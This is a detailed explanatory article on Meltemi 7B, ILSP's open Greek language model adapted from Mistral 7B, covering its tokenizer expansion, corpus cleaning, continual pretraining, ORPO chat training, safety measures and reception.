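# Meltemi 7B, the first open large language model for Greek

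## Why ILSP built an open Greek model and what it released

Meltemi 7B is a large language model that can generate text and answer questions in Greek and English, and translate between them. The Institute for Language and Speech Processing (ILSP), a research institute in Athens, released it in March 2024 for anyone to download, and named it after the dry north wind that blows across the Aegean in summer. ILSP built it by taking Mistral 7B, a mostly English model by the French company Mistral AI, and training it further on a large collection of Greek text.

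According to Greek News Agenda's *Meltemi the first Greek Large Language Model*, ILSP began in 1985 as a small team of linguists and computer specialists working on the machine translation project EUROTRA, became a research institute in 1991 and joined the newly founded Athena Research Center in 2003. Its staff had collected Greek texts since the 1990s, so the Meltemi team had existing data to draw on.

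### Tokens, parameters and the trouble with Greek

A language model predicts which token is likely to come next in a text. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a single character, and a tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The model calculates its predictions using parameters, which are numbers that training gradually adjusts to improve those predictions. The "7B" in Meltemi 7B means that the model has roughly seven billion parameters.

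ILSP made both a base model and an instruct model. Developers train a base model (or foundation model) on a huge amount of ordinary text. It can only continue the text it receives, so it may follow a question with more questions. To get an instruct model (or chat version), which answers the question, developers train the base model again on examples of requests and good replies.

The text used in the first stage of training largely determines which languages a model handles well, and most of it was English. *Meltemi* (Voukoutis, Roussis and colleagues, 2024), the ILSP team's paper, attributes this to economics, because English and Chinese have enough users to justify the large upfront investment. Team member Georgios Paraskevopoulos estimates that Greek has about 15 million speakers. The open models of the time had learned little from Greek text. BLOOM and Pythia used only a small part of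 the available Greek data, and Meta's LLaMA used none, according to *γλωσσAPI* (2024), a presentation by EELLAK, a Greek association for open-source software.

The Greek alphabet was another problem. Mistral's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens contained no meaningful pieces of Greek words, so the tokenizer fell back on single characters, as ILSP's director explained in a training seminar (Katsouros (2025), in *Training the Greek LLM Meltemi*). In the team's samples of about two million words in each language, Mistral's tokenizer needed an average of 6.80 tokens per Greek word and 1.49 per English word. Researchers call this average the tokenizer's fertility. The model has to do a round of computation for every token, so a Greek text took more than four times as much computation to process as an English text with the same number of words.

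High fertility also uses up the context, the amount of text that a model can take into account at once. At the measured rates, Mistral 7B's context of 8,192 tokens holds about 5,500 English words but only about 1,200 Greek ones. Katsouros adds that a model that receives Greek as a string of letters has more trouble capturing meaning. To address this, ILSP added Greek tokens to the vocabulary, which lowered Greek fertility to 1.52 and made room for about 5,400 Greek words in the same context.

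### Why ILSP adapted an existing model

The project dates from 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. ILSP's deputy director, Nasos Katsamanis, told the newspaper *Kathimerini* that it started after colleagues visiting from the United States asked what the institute was doing for Greek. Around the same time, he said, a well-known figure in the field asked scathingly on Twitter whether the Athena Research Center would ever produce a Greek language model. Athena Research Center's *The team behind Meltemi talks to "Kathimerini"* (June 2024) places the decision around June 2023. If that is right, ILSP decided to build a Greek model some months before Mistral 7B existed.

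ILSP adapted an existing model because training one from scratch takes far more computing and data, and it was short of both. Training from scratch was possible in principle, as the developers of Jais, a model for Arabic and English, had shown. They made up for the shortage of Arabic text by translating English text. Katsamanis said that researchers knew OpenAI's techniques, but ILSP lacked OpenAI's funding. Even for adapting a model, the cloud machines cost about $100 an hour, and Paraskevopoulos recalled a moment when a three-day mistake would have cost the team more than $7,000.

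The cheaper route was continual pretraining, in which the developer resumes training a finished base model on a large new body of text, in this case mostly Greek. Katsouros gives three arguments for it: the model keeps knowledge from its earlier training, the work costs less, and the result can even be better than training from scratch, since abilities learned in one language carry over to another. ILSP did not test the last argument, which would have required training a second Greek model from scratch. Katsouros says the team had to reserve its hardware for fixed dates and could not try every option, so it based most decisions on intuition and the published literature.

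That literature was encouraging. In 2023 the nonprofit LAION had released LeoLM, a German model made by further training Meta's Llama 2. LAION's *LeoLM* describes a release much like ILSP's, with base models that have a context of about 8,000 tokens and a set of German tests. Voukoutis and colleagues also cite Águila, which extended Falcon-7B to Spanish and Catalan, and similar work for Portuguese and Bulgarian. The closest precedents were two Japanese models, whose developers had also started from Mistral 7B. Greek was perhaps a harder case than some of these. Paraskevopoulos pointed out that a Portuguese speaker can follow Spanish, so a model for one helps with the other, while Greek has no similarly close language.

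Katsouros says ILSP picked Mistral 7B for its good performance at the time and its license. Mistral AI's announcement, *Mistral 7B* (27 September 2023), reports that the 7.3-billion-parameter model beat the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on every benchmark. Size mattered to a team with little money, because larger models are more expensive to train and use. The results don't show how well the model handled Greek, however, and Katsouros notes that it had been trained on little Greek text. ILSP chose it for its general ability and expected to add the Greek training itself.

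Mistral's license mattered because Meltemi consists largely of modified Mistral parameters, and ILSP could pass on only the rights it had received. Mistral AI had released its model under Apache 2.0, a standard software license that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the work, including commercially. LeoLM, by contrast, came with Meta's own Llama 2 license.

### What ILSP wanted from it

Athena Research Center's launch announcement, *Athena proudly announces the launch of Meltemi!* (2024), presents the model as part of a wider shift toward adapting open models to people's own languages. This gives local communities an alternative to "commercial, siloed solutions" and control over building models that are safe and suited to their purpose. For example, a hospital or ministry with the model's files can run the model on its own machines and train it further on its own documents, without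 sending anything to a foreign company.

Voukoutis and colleagues make a more political case that local institutions should include capable native models in their strategic plans. They argue that AI, like the internet in the late 1990s, is a novelty becoming a basic utility. They also want models for smaller languages to take account of local culture, laws and customs.

Katsouros gave the fullest list of reasons for open models in his January 2025 slides. Open models should give people modern AI without prohibitive costs. They should counter the under-representation of languages like Greek, and so help to preserve cultural heritage and provide tools for education. They should also let outsiders "inspect, verify, and improve the models", draw contributions from a community of users, and help more people to learn AI skills. The slides came ten months after the release, and they have a heading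 for transparency, which the launch announcement does not mention. Support for the language has been a consistent aim, and in 2024 Katsouros said, "We are here to support the digital survival of the Greek language".

### The releases

ILSP released Meltemi on 26 March 2024, according to its page for a successor model, *Llama-Krikri-8B-Instruct-v1.5*. The Athena Research Center announced the release two days later. It consisted of a base model, Meltemi-7B-v1, and a chat version, Meltemi-7B-Instruct-v1, both with a context length of 8,192 tokens.

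ILSP trained the model on Amazon's cloud, which it accessed through GRNET, the Greek national network for research and technology. GRNET had signed an agreement with Amazon Web Services and the cloud company Rackspace in November 2022 under OCRE, a European purchasing scheme. Louridas (2024), in *The Current AI Landscape in Greece*, puts the resources available to Greek users at €5 million. By December 2024, 173 projects from 46 institutions had used about €2 million of computing, nearly all of it for AI. Luleå University of Technology in Sweden also lent the Meltemi team computing power.

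In July 2024 ILSP replaced both models with version 1.5, after enlarging the Greek part of the training text from 28.5 to 43.4 billion tokens. The paper by Voukoutis and colleagues, which appeared at the end of that month, describes version 1.5 but calls it simply "Meltemi 7B". The paper's figures therefore differ from those in the launch announcement, which are for version 1.

| Release | Date | Contents |
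|---|---|---|
| Meltemi-7B-v1 | 26 March 2024 | Base model |
| Meltemi-7B-Instruct-v1 | 26 March 2024 | Chat version |
| Instruct-v1, AWQ | 29 March 2024 | Chat version, compressed to 4 bits |
| Instruct-v1, Bits and Bytes | By January 2025 | Chat version, compressed to 4 bits |
| Instruct-v1, GGUF | By January 2025 | Chat version for programs such as llama.cpp and Ollama |
| Meltemi-7B-v1.5 and Instruct-v1.5 | July 2024 | Retrained base model and chat version |

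The three compressed releases are quantized, meaning they store each parameter with less precision and so need less memory. The full files of ILSP's *Meltemi-7B-v1.5* take up about 15 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and a model of this size needs a powerful graphics card. At 4 bits, it shrinks to roughly a quarter of that size and fits on many ordinary computers, usually with some loss of quality. Katsouros describes the Bits and Bytes version as fast and the AWQ version as slower but possibly slightly better. ILSP had by then also set up a web page for chatting with Meltemi without installing anything, and an interface for other programs to query it.

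### What "first" and "open" mean

ILSP has worded its claim to be first in several ways. The launch announcement calls Meltemi "the first open-source Large Language Model for Greek", and the paper calls it "the first dedicated open LLM", where "dedicated" distinguishes it from multilingual models that included some Greek. The claim also depends on the word "large", because smaller open models for Greek had existed for years.

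*GREEK-BERT* (2020), by Koutsikakis and colleagues, introduced a model trained on 29 gigabytes of Greek text. It can analyze text, for example to sort documents by topic, but cannot hold a conversation. *GreekBART* (2023) followed with a model trained on 87.6 gigabytes, which can also produce text, such as a summary of an article. Neither model is a general text generator like ChatGPT.

The Hellenic Army Academy and Technical University of Crete's *Greek (el) GPT2 model* comes closer. Its makers trained GPT-2, OpenAI's English text generator, further on Greek. They recommended this approach as cheaper than starting from scratch, especially for languages with few resources. ILSP reasoned the same way, and both models have an Apache 2.0 license. The files of an improved version, lighteternal's *gpt2-finetuned-greek*, date from 2021 or earlier. ILSP's *Celebrating International Greek Language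 Day* (2025) calls Meltemi "the first open LLM designed for Greek text generation", which is true only if the Greek GPT-2 is too small to count as a large language model. It has 117 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as Meltemi.

Meltemi is less open than the phrase "open-source" in the announcement might suggest. The weights (the model's parameters) are public under Apache 2.0 in every version, and the six Greek test sets ILSP used to evaluate the model are also public. Voukoutis and colleagues name their main sources of training text, describe how they filtered them and give the training settings, but they link to neither the finished corpus nor their own training code. Katsouros's list of the project's outcomes includes neither. Early in 2025, ILSP had 20 datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and the ten most recently updated were test sets, translations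 and speech recordings. An outside team could follow the general method but could not repeat the training exactly.

Copyright is a likely reason. Katsouros counts it among the project's main difficulties, both for using Greek texts and for sharing them. His colleague Sokratis Sofianopoulos said in 2024 that the team wanted its future data to be free of copyright restrictions, which suggests some of the data used for the first version had them.

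ILSP could not disclose all of the data behind Meltemi because the model is built on Mistral 7B. Mistral AI does not disclose its training datasets, citing the protection of its intellectual property, so Voukoutis and colleagues could only infer that Mistral 7B was trained mostly on English. This limits the inspection and verification that Katsouros hopes for. People can test and alter Meltemi's behavior, but they cannot trace a false or biased answer back to its source in Mistral's data.

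Some advocates of open software refuse to call such models open-source. Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, accuses Mistral AI of "open-washing" for blurring the difference between open weights and open source. LeoLM is built on Llama 2, much as Meltemi is built on Mistral 7B. The index rates LeoLM's openness as "limited" and records that Meta did not disclose its training data. In Greece, EELLAK was planning its own language model in the summer of 2024. Melidis (2024) described the goal as a Greek model open in its source code, data, models and governance.

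## How Mistral 7B was retrained on Greek

ILSP first assembled a corpus, the body of text the model would train on. Voukoutis and colleagues gathered as much Greek text as they could and then removed the poor-quality parts. They used Wikipedia, EU law, parliamentary proceedings, theses and abstracts from Greek academic repositories, and the text collections of two language projects, ELRC-SHARE and CLARIN-EL. They also took Greek text from MaCoCu and CulturaX, two large web collections whose makers had already filtered them. The model's information runs up to September 2023. The team did not publish a breakdown of the Greek text by source, so it is unclear how much came from the web.

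The English part came largely from the same kinds of sources: Wikipedia, EU law and English-language papers in Greek repositories. ILSP also added material from AutoMathText, a collection of mathematical documents and code. Its makers had used the language model Qwen-72B to score each document from 0 to 1 for mathematical relevance and educational value, and ILSP kept those that scored at least 0.70. A small third part was parallel text, meaning English sentences paired with their Greek translations.

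### Filtering and deduplication

The sources varied so much in quality that the team inspected each one by hand and cleaned them in different ways. It dropped documents with fewer than 300 characters, fewer than six words, or any word longer than 60 characters. It also dropped those containing the placeholder text "lorem ipsum" or two or more entries from its own list of Greek bad words. If a document came with its web address, the team checked it against a blacklist of about 500 addresses. Extracting text from PDF files often joins words together or splits them into single letters, so the team cut the passages where this had happened.

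To judge fluency, the team used Monocleaner, which scores paragraphs with a simple statistical model of word sequences. Documents such as academic PDFs needed a score of at least 0.7. For parallel text, the team used two tools to check that paired sentences were translations of each other. LASER compares the similarity of a pair with the similarity of each sentence to its nearest alternatives. ILSP set the threshold at 1.06, so the pair had to be at least 6% closer than those alternatives. The pair also needed a score of at least 0.7 from BiCleaner AI.

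ILSP next removed duplicate documents. *Krikri* (Roussis, Voukoutis et al., 2025), the paper on ILSP's successor model, notes that this lowers training costs, improves performance and makes a model less likely to memorize its training text. Comparing every document with every other would have taken far too long, so ILSP used a shortcut called MinHash.

The program breaks each document into overlapping sequences of five words. It measures the similarity of two documents by their Jaccard index, which is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences in the two together. ILSP set the threshold at 0.8, so two documents with 100 sequences each count as duplicates if they share at least 89. MinHash estimates the index without comparing the full sets. It runs every sequence through 128 functions that each turn it into an effectively random number, and keeps only the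 lowest number from each function. For each function, the chance that two documents have the same lowest number equals their Jaccard index, so the share of the 128 numbers that match is a good estimate of the index. Locality-sensitive hashing then groups similar documents so that the program compares only likely matches.

ILSP deduplicated the text twice, first within each source that had not already been deduplicated and then across the whole corpus. The second pass can catch, for example, a law that appears both in an official database and on a web page. Roussis and colleagues point out that deduplicating across sources can also remove good documents and hurt performance. For the successor model, they compensated by repeating important sources, such as legal and medical texts. Voukoutis and colleagues mention no such correction for Meltemi. For the parallel text, they used a stricter rule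 that allowed each Greek or English sentence to appear only once.

### What changed between the two versions

Voukoutis and colleagues published the token counts for version 1 with the model, and those for version 1.5 in their paper.

| Part of the corpus | Version 1 | Version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Greek | 28.56 billion tokens (72.0%) | 43.38 billion tokens (79.5%) |
| English | 10.48 billion (26.4%) | 10.54 billion (19.3%) |
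| Parallel | 0.63 billion (1.6%) | 0.63 billion (1.2%) |
| Total | 39.67 billion | 54.56 billion |

The Greek part grew by about half, while the English part hardly changed. The paper's abstract confusingly describes "a 40 billion token Greek corpus", but that number matches the total for version 1, which includes more than 10 billion English tokens.

ILSP included the English text to prevent catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on new data. The most direct protection is to mix in some of the model's original training text, but Mistral AI has not disclosed that text, so ILSP chose its own English text instead.

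Later research supports the decision to include English in the training data. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) trained one copy of Llama 2 7B further on Basque alone and another on Basque mixed with English. English made up 20% of the tokens in the mix, nearly the same share as in Meltemi 1.5. The two models predicted Basque text about equally well, but the one trained with English scored 34.1% on Basque tests, compared with 28.9% for the one trained on Basque alone.

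The researchers traced the gap to the ability to learn a task from a few examples. In one exercise, the model sees several lists of numbers, each followed by its largest number, and must then give the largest number in a new list. The original Llama 2 got 44.7% right, the version trained on Basque and English got 43.4%, and the version trained on Basque alone got 20.1%. Most of that drop occurred in the first few training steps. Results were similar for Arabic and Indonesian, but with the newer Llama 3.1 the gap on the Basque tests shrank to 0.9 points. Mistral 7B is stronger than Llama 2 and older than Llama 3.1, so it is hard to guess how much including English helped Meltemi.

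The parallel text had other purposes. Voukoutis and colleagues cite research showing that such data improves translation, and limited evidence that language models handle questions in other languages partly by working in English. Katsouros says ILSP wanted the model to learn how the two languages relate and to switch between them in its answers when necessary.

### Adding Greek tokens

Katsouros explains that the team sampled 10 million words from all parts of the corpus to find useful Greek tokens. It trained a new tokenizer on the sample with SentencePiece, a standard program that builds a vocabulary from frequent strings of characters. It then added the tokens that Mistral lacked, which expanded the vocabulary from 32,000 tokens to 61,362.

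The resulting drop in Greek fertility, from 6.80 to 1.52, more than quadrupled the number of Greek words that fit in the context window. English fertility also fell slightly, from 1.49 to 1.44, probably because the sample included some English text.

Training also took less compute, because the model had fewer tokens to process. If ILSP counted its corpus in the new tokens, the 43.4 billion Greek tokens used for version 1.5 correspond to about 28.5 billion words. Mistral's original tokenizer would have split those words into about 194 billion tokens.

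A large general vocabulary is less effective for Greek than one made for the language. Roussis and colleagues measured 2.73 tokens per Greek word for Llama 3.1, which has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. They built Meltemi's successor, Llama-Krikri-8B, on Llama 3.1 and reduced the figure to 1.65 by adding 20,992 tokens to the vocabulary. Meltemi's tokenizer still uses fewer tokens per Greek word than Llama-Krikri's.

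The new tokens also made the model slightly bigger. Mistral 7B's input layer has one row for each token, an embedding made up of 4,096 numbers. The output layer, which produces the prediction, has another row of 4,096 numbers for each token. With the vocabulary size rounded up to a multiple of eight for efficiency, ILSP added 29,368 rows to each layer. This added 29,368 × 4,096 × 2, or about 240 million, parameters, an increase of roughly 3%. The files ILSP published for version 1.5 are consistent with this calculation, since they total 14.97 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, or about 7.5 billion parameters.

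ILSP took its new tokens from a separately trained tokenizer, which is not always the best method. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) compares this method with continuing to train the original tokenizer on new text. For Llama 2, which has a 32,000-token vocabulary like Mistral's, continued training compressed Azerbaijani text 22% better and Belarusian text 6% better when the most tokens were added. For Arabic and Bengali it made almost no difference. Llama 2 probably has many more tokens for the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets than for the Arabic and Bengali scripts, and continued training can build on them. Mistral's tokenizer split Greek into single letters, so the results for Greek may well be closer to those for Arabic and Bengali. If so, ILSP lost little by using a separate tokenizer.

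### Where the new embeddings started

Mistral's training had produced embeddings for the old tokens but not for the new ones, so ILSP had to give the new ones starting values. ILSP's accounts of how it did so differ.

According to Voukoutis and colleagues, each new token's embedding started as the average of the embeddings of the old tokens it replaced. For the word και ("and"), these would be the tokens for κ, α and ι. The team did the same in the output layer. In his slides of January 2025, Katsouros describes a different method, in which the team drew the new embeddings at random from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of all the original embeddings. ILSP may have changed its method between versions, but it has not explained the discrepancy.

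Averaging uses some information about the word, but single letters provide little of it. An average ignores order, so νότος ("south") and τόνος ("tone"), which have the same letters, would start with identical embeddings.

Yamaguchi, Villavicencio and Aletras (2024), in *How Can We Effectively Expand the Vocabulary of LLMs*, compared the two methods on Llama 2 in ten languages, including Greek. The model predicted Greek text better with averaging, scoring a perplexity of 6.0 compared with 7.1 for random draws (lower is better). The advantage almost disappeared in practical tasks. Translation into Greek scored 0.14 with averaging and 0.13 with random draws, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Greek summaries were marginally better with random draws. The study also focused on languages with very little data, and used only 30,000 sentences and 100 new tokens. ILSP trained its embeddings on billions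 of tokens, which probably removed most of the difference.

### The two stages of training

ILSP first trained only the new embeddings and the matching rows of the output layer, keeping all of Mistral's own parameters frozen. Roussis and colleagues, who repeated this stage for Krikri, explain that it limits the disruption to the existing parameters. Otherwise, training would adjust those parameters to fit embeddings that do not yet mean anything. In the second stage, ILSP trained the whole model.

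| Setting | Stage 1: new embeddings only | Stage 2: all parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 2,500 | 24,800 |
| Tokens per step | 1.5 million | 4.5 million |
| Total tokens (calculated) | 3.75 billion | 111.6 billion |
| Steps to reach the highest learning rate | 250 | 248 |
| Highest learning rate | 0.00025 | 0.000025 |
| Lowest learning rate | 0.000025 | 0.0000025 |

The second stage's token total is about twice the size of the version 1.5 corpus, so the model was trained on the whole corpus about twice. Katsouros says the first stage used 10% of the corpus. The 3.75 billion tokens calculated for that stage are close to 10% of the version 1 corpus, but only about 7% of the larger version 1.5 corpus.

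The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it at the start of training and then lower it gradually, so that the model makes large changes early and fine adjustments later. Training therefore ends at a low rate, and if a developer continues at that rate, the model changes too slowly to learn a new language well.

ILSP's solution was to raise the learning rate and then lower it again. It took this method from *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues, 2024), which tested it on models with 405 million parameters. These were trained on 300 billion tokens of mostly English text, then on about 200 billion tokens of German. The models learned German better when the learning rate rose and fell again than when it stayed constant. A higher peak rate made them learn more from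 the new data but also forget more of the earlier data.

To limit the forgetting, Ibrahim and colleagues mixed old data into the German training data, at 25% of the total. The resulting model performed about as well on average as one trained from scratch on both datasets, and took much less computing. They found that the length of the warm-up, when the learning rate rises, made little difference in the end, though skipping it caused a temporary jump in errors. ILSP's warm-up in the second stage lasted 1% of the steps, the same proportion that Ibrahim and colleagues used in most of their experiments.

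After the warm-up, ILSP lowered the rate along a cosine curve:

rate = lowest + ½ × (highest − lowest) × (1 + cos(π × p))

Here p is the fraction of the decline completed, from 0 to 1. The rate falls slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again toward the end. In the second stage, ILSP kept the rate at its minimum for the last 10% of the steps.

The learning rate in the second stage peaked at 0.000025, which was low. Elhady and colleagues used a rate four times as high for Llama 2, and ILSP later used one twelve times as high for Krikri. Ibrahim and colleagues' reasoning implies that a low peak should help a model keep its English but make it learn Greek somewhat less well. Meltemi still lost some accuracy in English, and ILSP has not explained how it chose the rate.

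### Computing and energy

ILSP trained the base model on a single rented Amazon machine with eight NVIDIA H100 graphics processors. The final run took about 17 days, according to Katsouros. If the 17 days cover only the second stage, the machine processed about 76,000 tokens per second. Experiments and failed runs took another eight days.

Voukoutis and colleagues put the energy consumption of Meltemi's development at 2,300 kilowatt-hours, but the processors' rated power suggests that this is too low. NVIDIA rates each H100 at up to 700 watts, so eight of them draw up to 5.6 kilowatts, which NVIDIA's *HGX H100 PCF Summary* also gives as the typical consumption of a board with eight H100s. At that power, they would use about 2,285 kilowatt-hours in 17 days, close to the reported figure, but 3,360 over the full 25 days.

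The published number therefore seems to cover only the processors, and only during the final run. A server also needs power for its other components, and NVIDIA lists a maximum of about 10.2 kilowatts for its own server with eight H100s. At that rate, a server would use about 6,100 kilowatt-hours in 25 days, not counting cooling for the building. This is an upper limit, since a server does not always draw its maximum power. None of these figures include the energy Mistral AI had already used to train the original model.

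### What ILSP could not test

Researchers usually evaluate a choice with an ablation, a test that changes only that choice. ILSP has published no ablations for Meltemi. The fixed dates for its hardware left little time for experiments, and a full ablation would also have been expensive. The machines cost roughly $100 an hour, so repeating the 17-day run with one setting changed would have cost about $41,000.

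Shorter tests could have answered some of the questions. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the effect of using different shares of old data shows up very early in training, and they recommend trying several shares on a small number of tokens first. ILSP may have tried something similar during its eight days of experiments and failed runs, but it has not reported any such results.

Comparing Meltemi's two versions doesn't separate the effect of the amount of Greek text from that of the share of English, because both changed at the same time. For Krikri, ILSP did report average scores after each stage of training. Continual pretraining raised the Greek average by 8.7 points and lowered the English one by 4.0. A later stage with high-quality text and artificially generated questions and answers more than made up for the English loss. But Roussis and colleagues did not test the new vocabulary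 or the learning rate separately. For Meltemi, the published results don't show whether half as many new tokens would have worked as well, or whether more English text would have preserved some of the accuracy the model lost.

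## The chat version, its safety training and its reception

To turn Meltemi's base model into a chat version, ILSP needed examples of requests with good answers. Few existed in Greek, so it machine-translated English ones.

### Training on translated examples

The first chat version was trained on about 100,000 instruction-response pairs. According to Katsouros, these came from three public collections: Evol-Instruct, Capybara and the permissively licensed parts of Open-Platypus. In this method, called supervised fine-tuning, the model is trained to predict the response to each instruction, much as it was earlier trained to predict ordinary text.

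One example is a question about how many ways the letters of the word TARTAR can be rearranged. The response explains the formula for arranging objects when some are identical, which gives 90. Everything is in Greek except TARTAR, which is still in Latin letters. The translation doesn't affect the mathematics, but someone writing the exercise in Greek would probably have chosen a Greek word.

For version 1.5, ILSP used preference data, in which each example contains a request, a preferred answer and a rejected one, so the model learns what to imitate and what to avoid. Voukoutis and colleagues translated a mix of 12 preference datasets from Hugging Face. They kept examples whose preferred answer had a high rating and left out ties. They also fixed formatting errors and removed examples with inconsistent translations or excessive Unicode characters.

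This produced 89,730 Greek triplets. The team added 7,342 English ones "to mirror the initial training distribution", for a total of 97,072. The match is loose, since English makes up 7.6% of the triplets but 19.3% of the text used to train the base model.

ILSP also added system messages, which are instructions for how a chat model should behave throughout a conversation. It wrote its own in Greek and assigned them at random to examples that had none. Examples involving mathematics, programming, step-by-step reasoning or answering from retrieved documents got messages specific to those tasks.

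Training the chat version took two days on four NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics cards, compared with 17 days on eight H100s for the base model. Training made two passes through the data. The learning rate peaked at 0.000001, a twenty-fifth of the highest rate in the base model's second stage, and then fell to zero. Colleagues in the northern Greek city of Xanthi lent four A6000s for "internal validation", according to the paper, and these may be the same cards.

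### How ORPO uses the rejected answer

Version 1.5 was trained with odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which was then a new method. It was published in March 2024, the same month ILSP released the first Meltemi.

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, start from a weakness of supervised fine-tuning. They trained a small model, OPT-350M, only on the preferred answers in a set of conversations, and tracked the probability it assigned to the rejected ones. Both kinds of answer became more probable, because the training taught the model what a conversation looks like but did not penalize bad answers.

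ORPO adds such a penalty to the ordinary fine-tuning loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible:

loss = fine-tuning loss + λ × penalty

penalty = −log σ(log(odds of the preferred answer / odds of the rejected answer))

odds = p / (1 − p)

Here λ is a weight that the developer chooses, log is the natural logarithm, and σ is the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. ORPO normalizes the probability p for length by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these probabilities, which becomes extremely small for long answers. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, the product is 0.216, and p is its cube root, 0.6.

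Suppose the preferred answer has a p of 0.6 and the rejected one a p of 0.4. Their odds are 1.5 and 0.67, so the odds ratio is 2.25. The sigmoid of its logarithm is 2.25 / 3.25, or 0.69, and the penalty is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. The penalty shrinks as the model favors the preferred answer more strongly:

| p of preferred answer | p of rejected answer | Odds ratio | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 16 | 0.06 |
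| 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.25 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 1.18 |

The penalty is usually a small part of the total loss. Hong and colleagues set λ to 0.1 when they trained Mistral 7B. In the example above, the fine-tuning loss is −log 0.6, or 0.51, and the weighted penalty adds 0.04.

Earlier methods typically need a round of supervised fine-tuning first, and then a second copy of the model as a fixed reference during preference training. ORPO needs neither. *RainbowPO* (2024), which compares several preference methods, describes ORPO's fine-tuning term as regularization, which restrains how the model changes. Not needing a second seven-billion-parameter model was an advantage for a team training on four graphics cards.

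The evidence that ORPO also gives better answers was encouraging but limited. Hong and colleagues compared their ORPO version of Mistral 7B with Zephyr β, which other developers had made from the same base model with a two-step method. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an English test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the ORPO model won 12.2% of the time and Zephyr won 11.0%, each with a margin of error of about one point. ILSP's results don't show whether ORPO gives better answers in Greek. The new chat version scored 7.8 points higher than the old one on average, but ILSP had changed the base model and the training examples as well as the method.

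### Safety measures and the missing test

ILSP filtered the base model's training text for bad words and also left out Greek social media. According to the website Cosmos Philly, team member Dimitris Pappas said the team didn't want the model to pick up the toxicity found on platforms like Twitter. But the corpus included general web text, and ILSP has not said how much offensive material got through.

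Katsouros describes three safety measures for the chat version. ILSP machine-translated safety instructions from existing English datasets, and its staff wrote about 100 more in Greek. They also read the model's answers to unsafe requests, including requests for help making bombs or illegal substances, guidance on self-harm, explicit content or inappropriate jokes.

A hundred examples is very few, about one for every thousand instructions in the first chat version's training data. ILSP seems to have decided that such material deserved more weight. Roussis and colleagues repeated the handwritten safety examples in Krikri's training data and added preference data about "Greek-specific safety concerns and sensitivities".

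The paper's abstract says that "special care" went into aligning the chat model and removing toxic content. On the download page for *Meltemi-7B-Instruct-v1.5*, ILSP warns that the model "might generate misleading, harmful, and toxic content". The paper reports no dedicated safety test, so it gives users no way to tell how often the model produces such content. The closest test in ILSP's suite is TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions but not whether it produces insults, expresses prejudice or helps with a crime.

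Reading answers by hand can reveal serious failures, but ILSP has not published how many answers its staff read, how many were unsafe or what they changed as a result. In 2025 Roussis and colleagues acknowledged that they also had not systematically tested Krikri, a later model, for risks such as discrimination, hate speech and misinformation, and called for Greek resources to make such tests possible.

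Research on other models suggests that translated safety data probably helped. *Pak3H* (2026), a study of Urdu, cites earlier work in which preference training in English alone made models less toxic in 17 languages. The share of toxic output from one small model, mGPT, fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) tested four widely used models with unsafe requests in several languages. It also found some evidence that safety training in English carries over, but concluded that developers still need to work on safety directly in each language. ILSP's translated instructions were in Greek, but their content came from English.

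### What the translations may carry over

The most visible risk is unnatural Greek. ILSP's page for the chat version includes a sample exchange in which someone asks whether the model is conscious. The answer opens with "Ως μοντέλο γλώσσας AI", a word-for-word rendering of the stock English phrase "As an AI language model". ILSP's system message for the same exchange uses the normal Greek term, "γλωσσικό μοντέλο". One sample doesn't show how common the problem is, but one would expect such phrasing from a model that learned to converse from machine translations.

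The system message tells the model to be helpful and respectful "προς την χρήστρια ή τον χρήστη" (to the female or male user). Greek has feminine and masculine nouns where English has only "user", so a translation from English could easily have included just one of them.

Translation can also make the rankings inaccurate. The ratings were given to the original answers, so an answer that won because it was clear or witty may lose that advantage in Greek but keep its label. Translating two related texts separately can introduce differences that were not in the originals. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of Greek, cites such an effect in tests of whether one sentence follows from another, where separate translation leaves the two sentences with fewer words in common. If something similar happened to Meltemi's answer pairs, ORPO would have trained the model partly on differences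 created by translation. ILSP filtered out inconsistent translations, but it does not report having people rate the Greek answers again.

Values and assumptions are harder to detect. *Pak3H* argues that translation alone does not adapt training data to another culture. It cites a test of social bias for Pakistan whose makers had to add questions about local matters such as kinship groups and sectarianism. Similarly, translated English data probably contains little about prejudices particular to Greece, or about what Greeks consider polite or offensive. This fits poorly with ILSP's aim of a model that takes account of local culture, laws and customs. The base model learned from Greek laws and parliamentary debates, but most of the examples that taught the chat version how to answer were translated.

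ILSP later addressed the language problem when it developed Krikri. It had stronger models write new answers to translated requests, and used pairs of new and translated answers as preference data to reduce the effect of translation errors. Roussis and colleagues write that simple translations of instructions often miss nuances specific to a language. They say the shortage of Greek instruction data and the limited alignment methods of the time were among the reasons Meltemi was held back.

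### The "Greek ChatGPT"

On 4 June 2024 *Kathimerini* published an article by Sofia Christou on the Meltemi team, with a headline that means roughly "And there was the first 'Greek ChatGPT'". Athena Research Center repeated the label three days later. On 17 June Katsouros gave an interview to Naftemporiki TV, and the center's notice about it, *Digital Readiness of the Greek Language* (2024), called Meltemi "the first Greek system equivalent to chatGPT".

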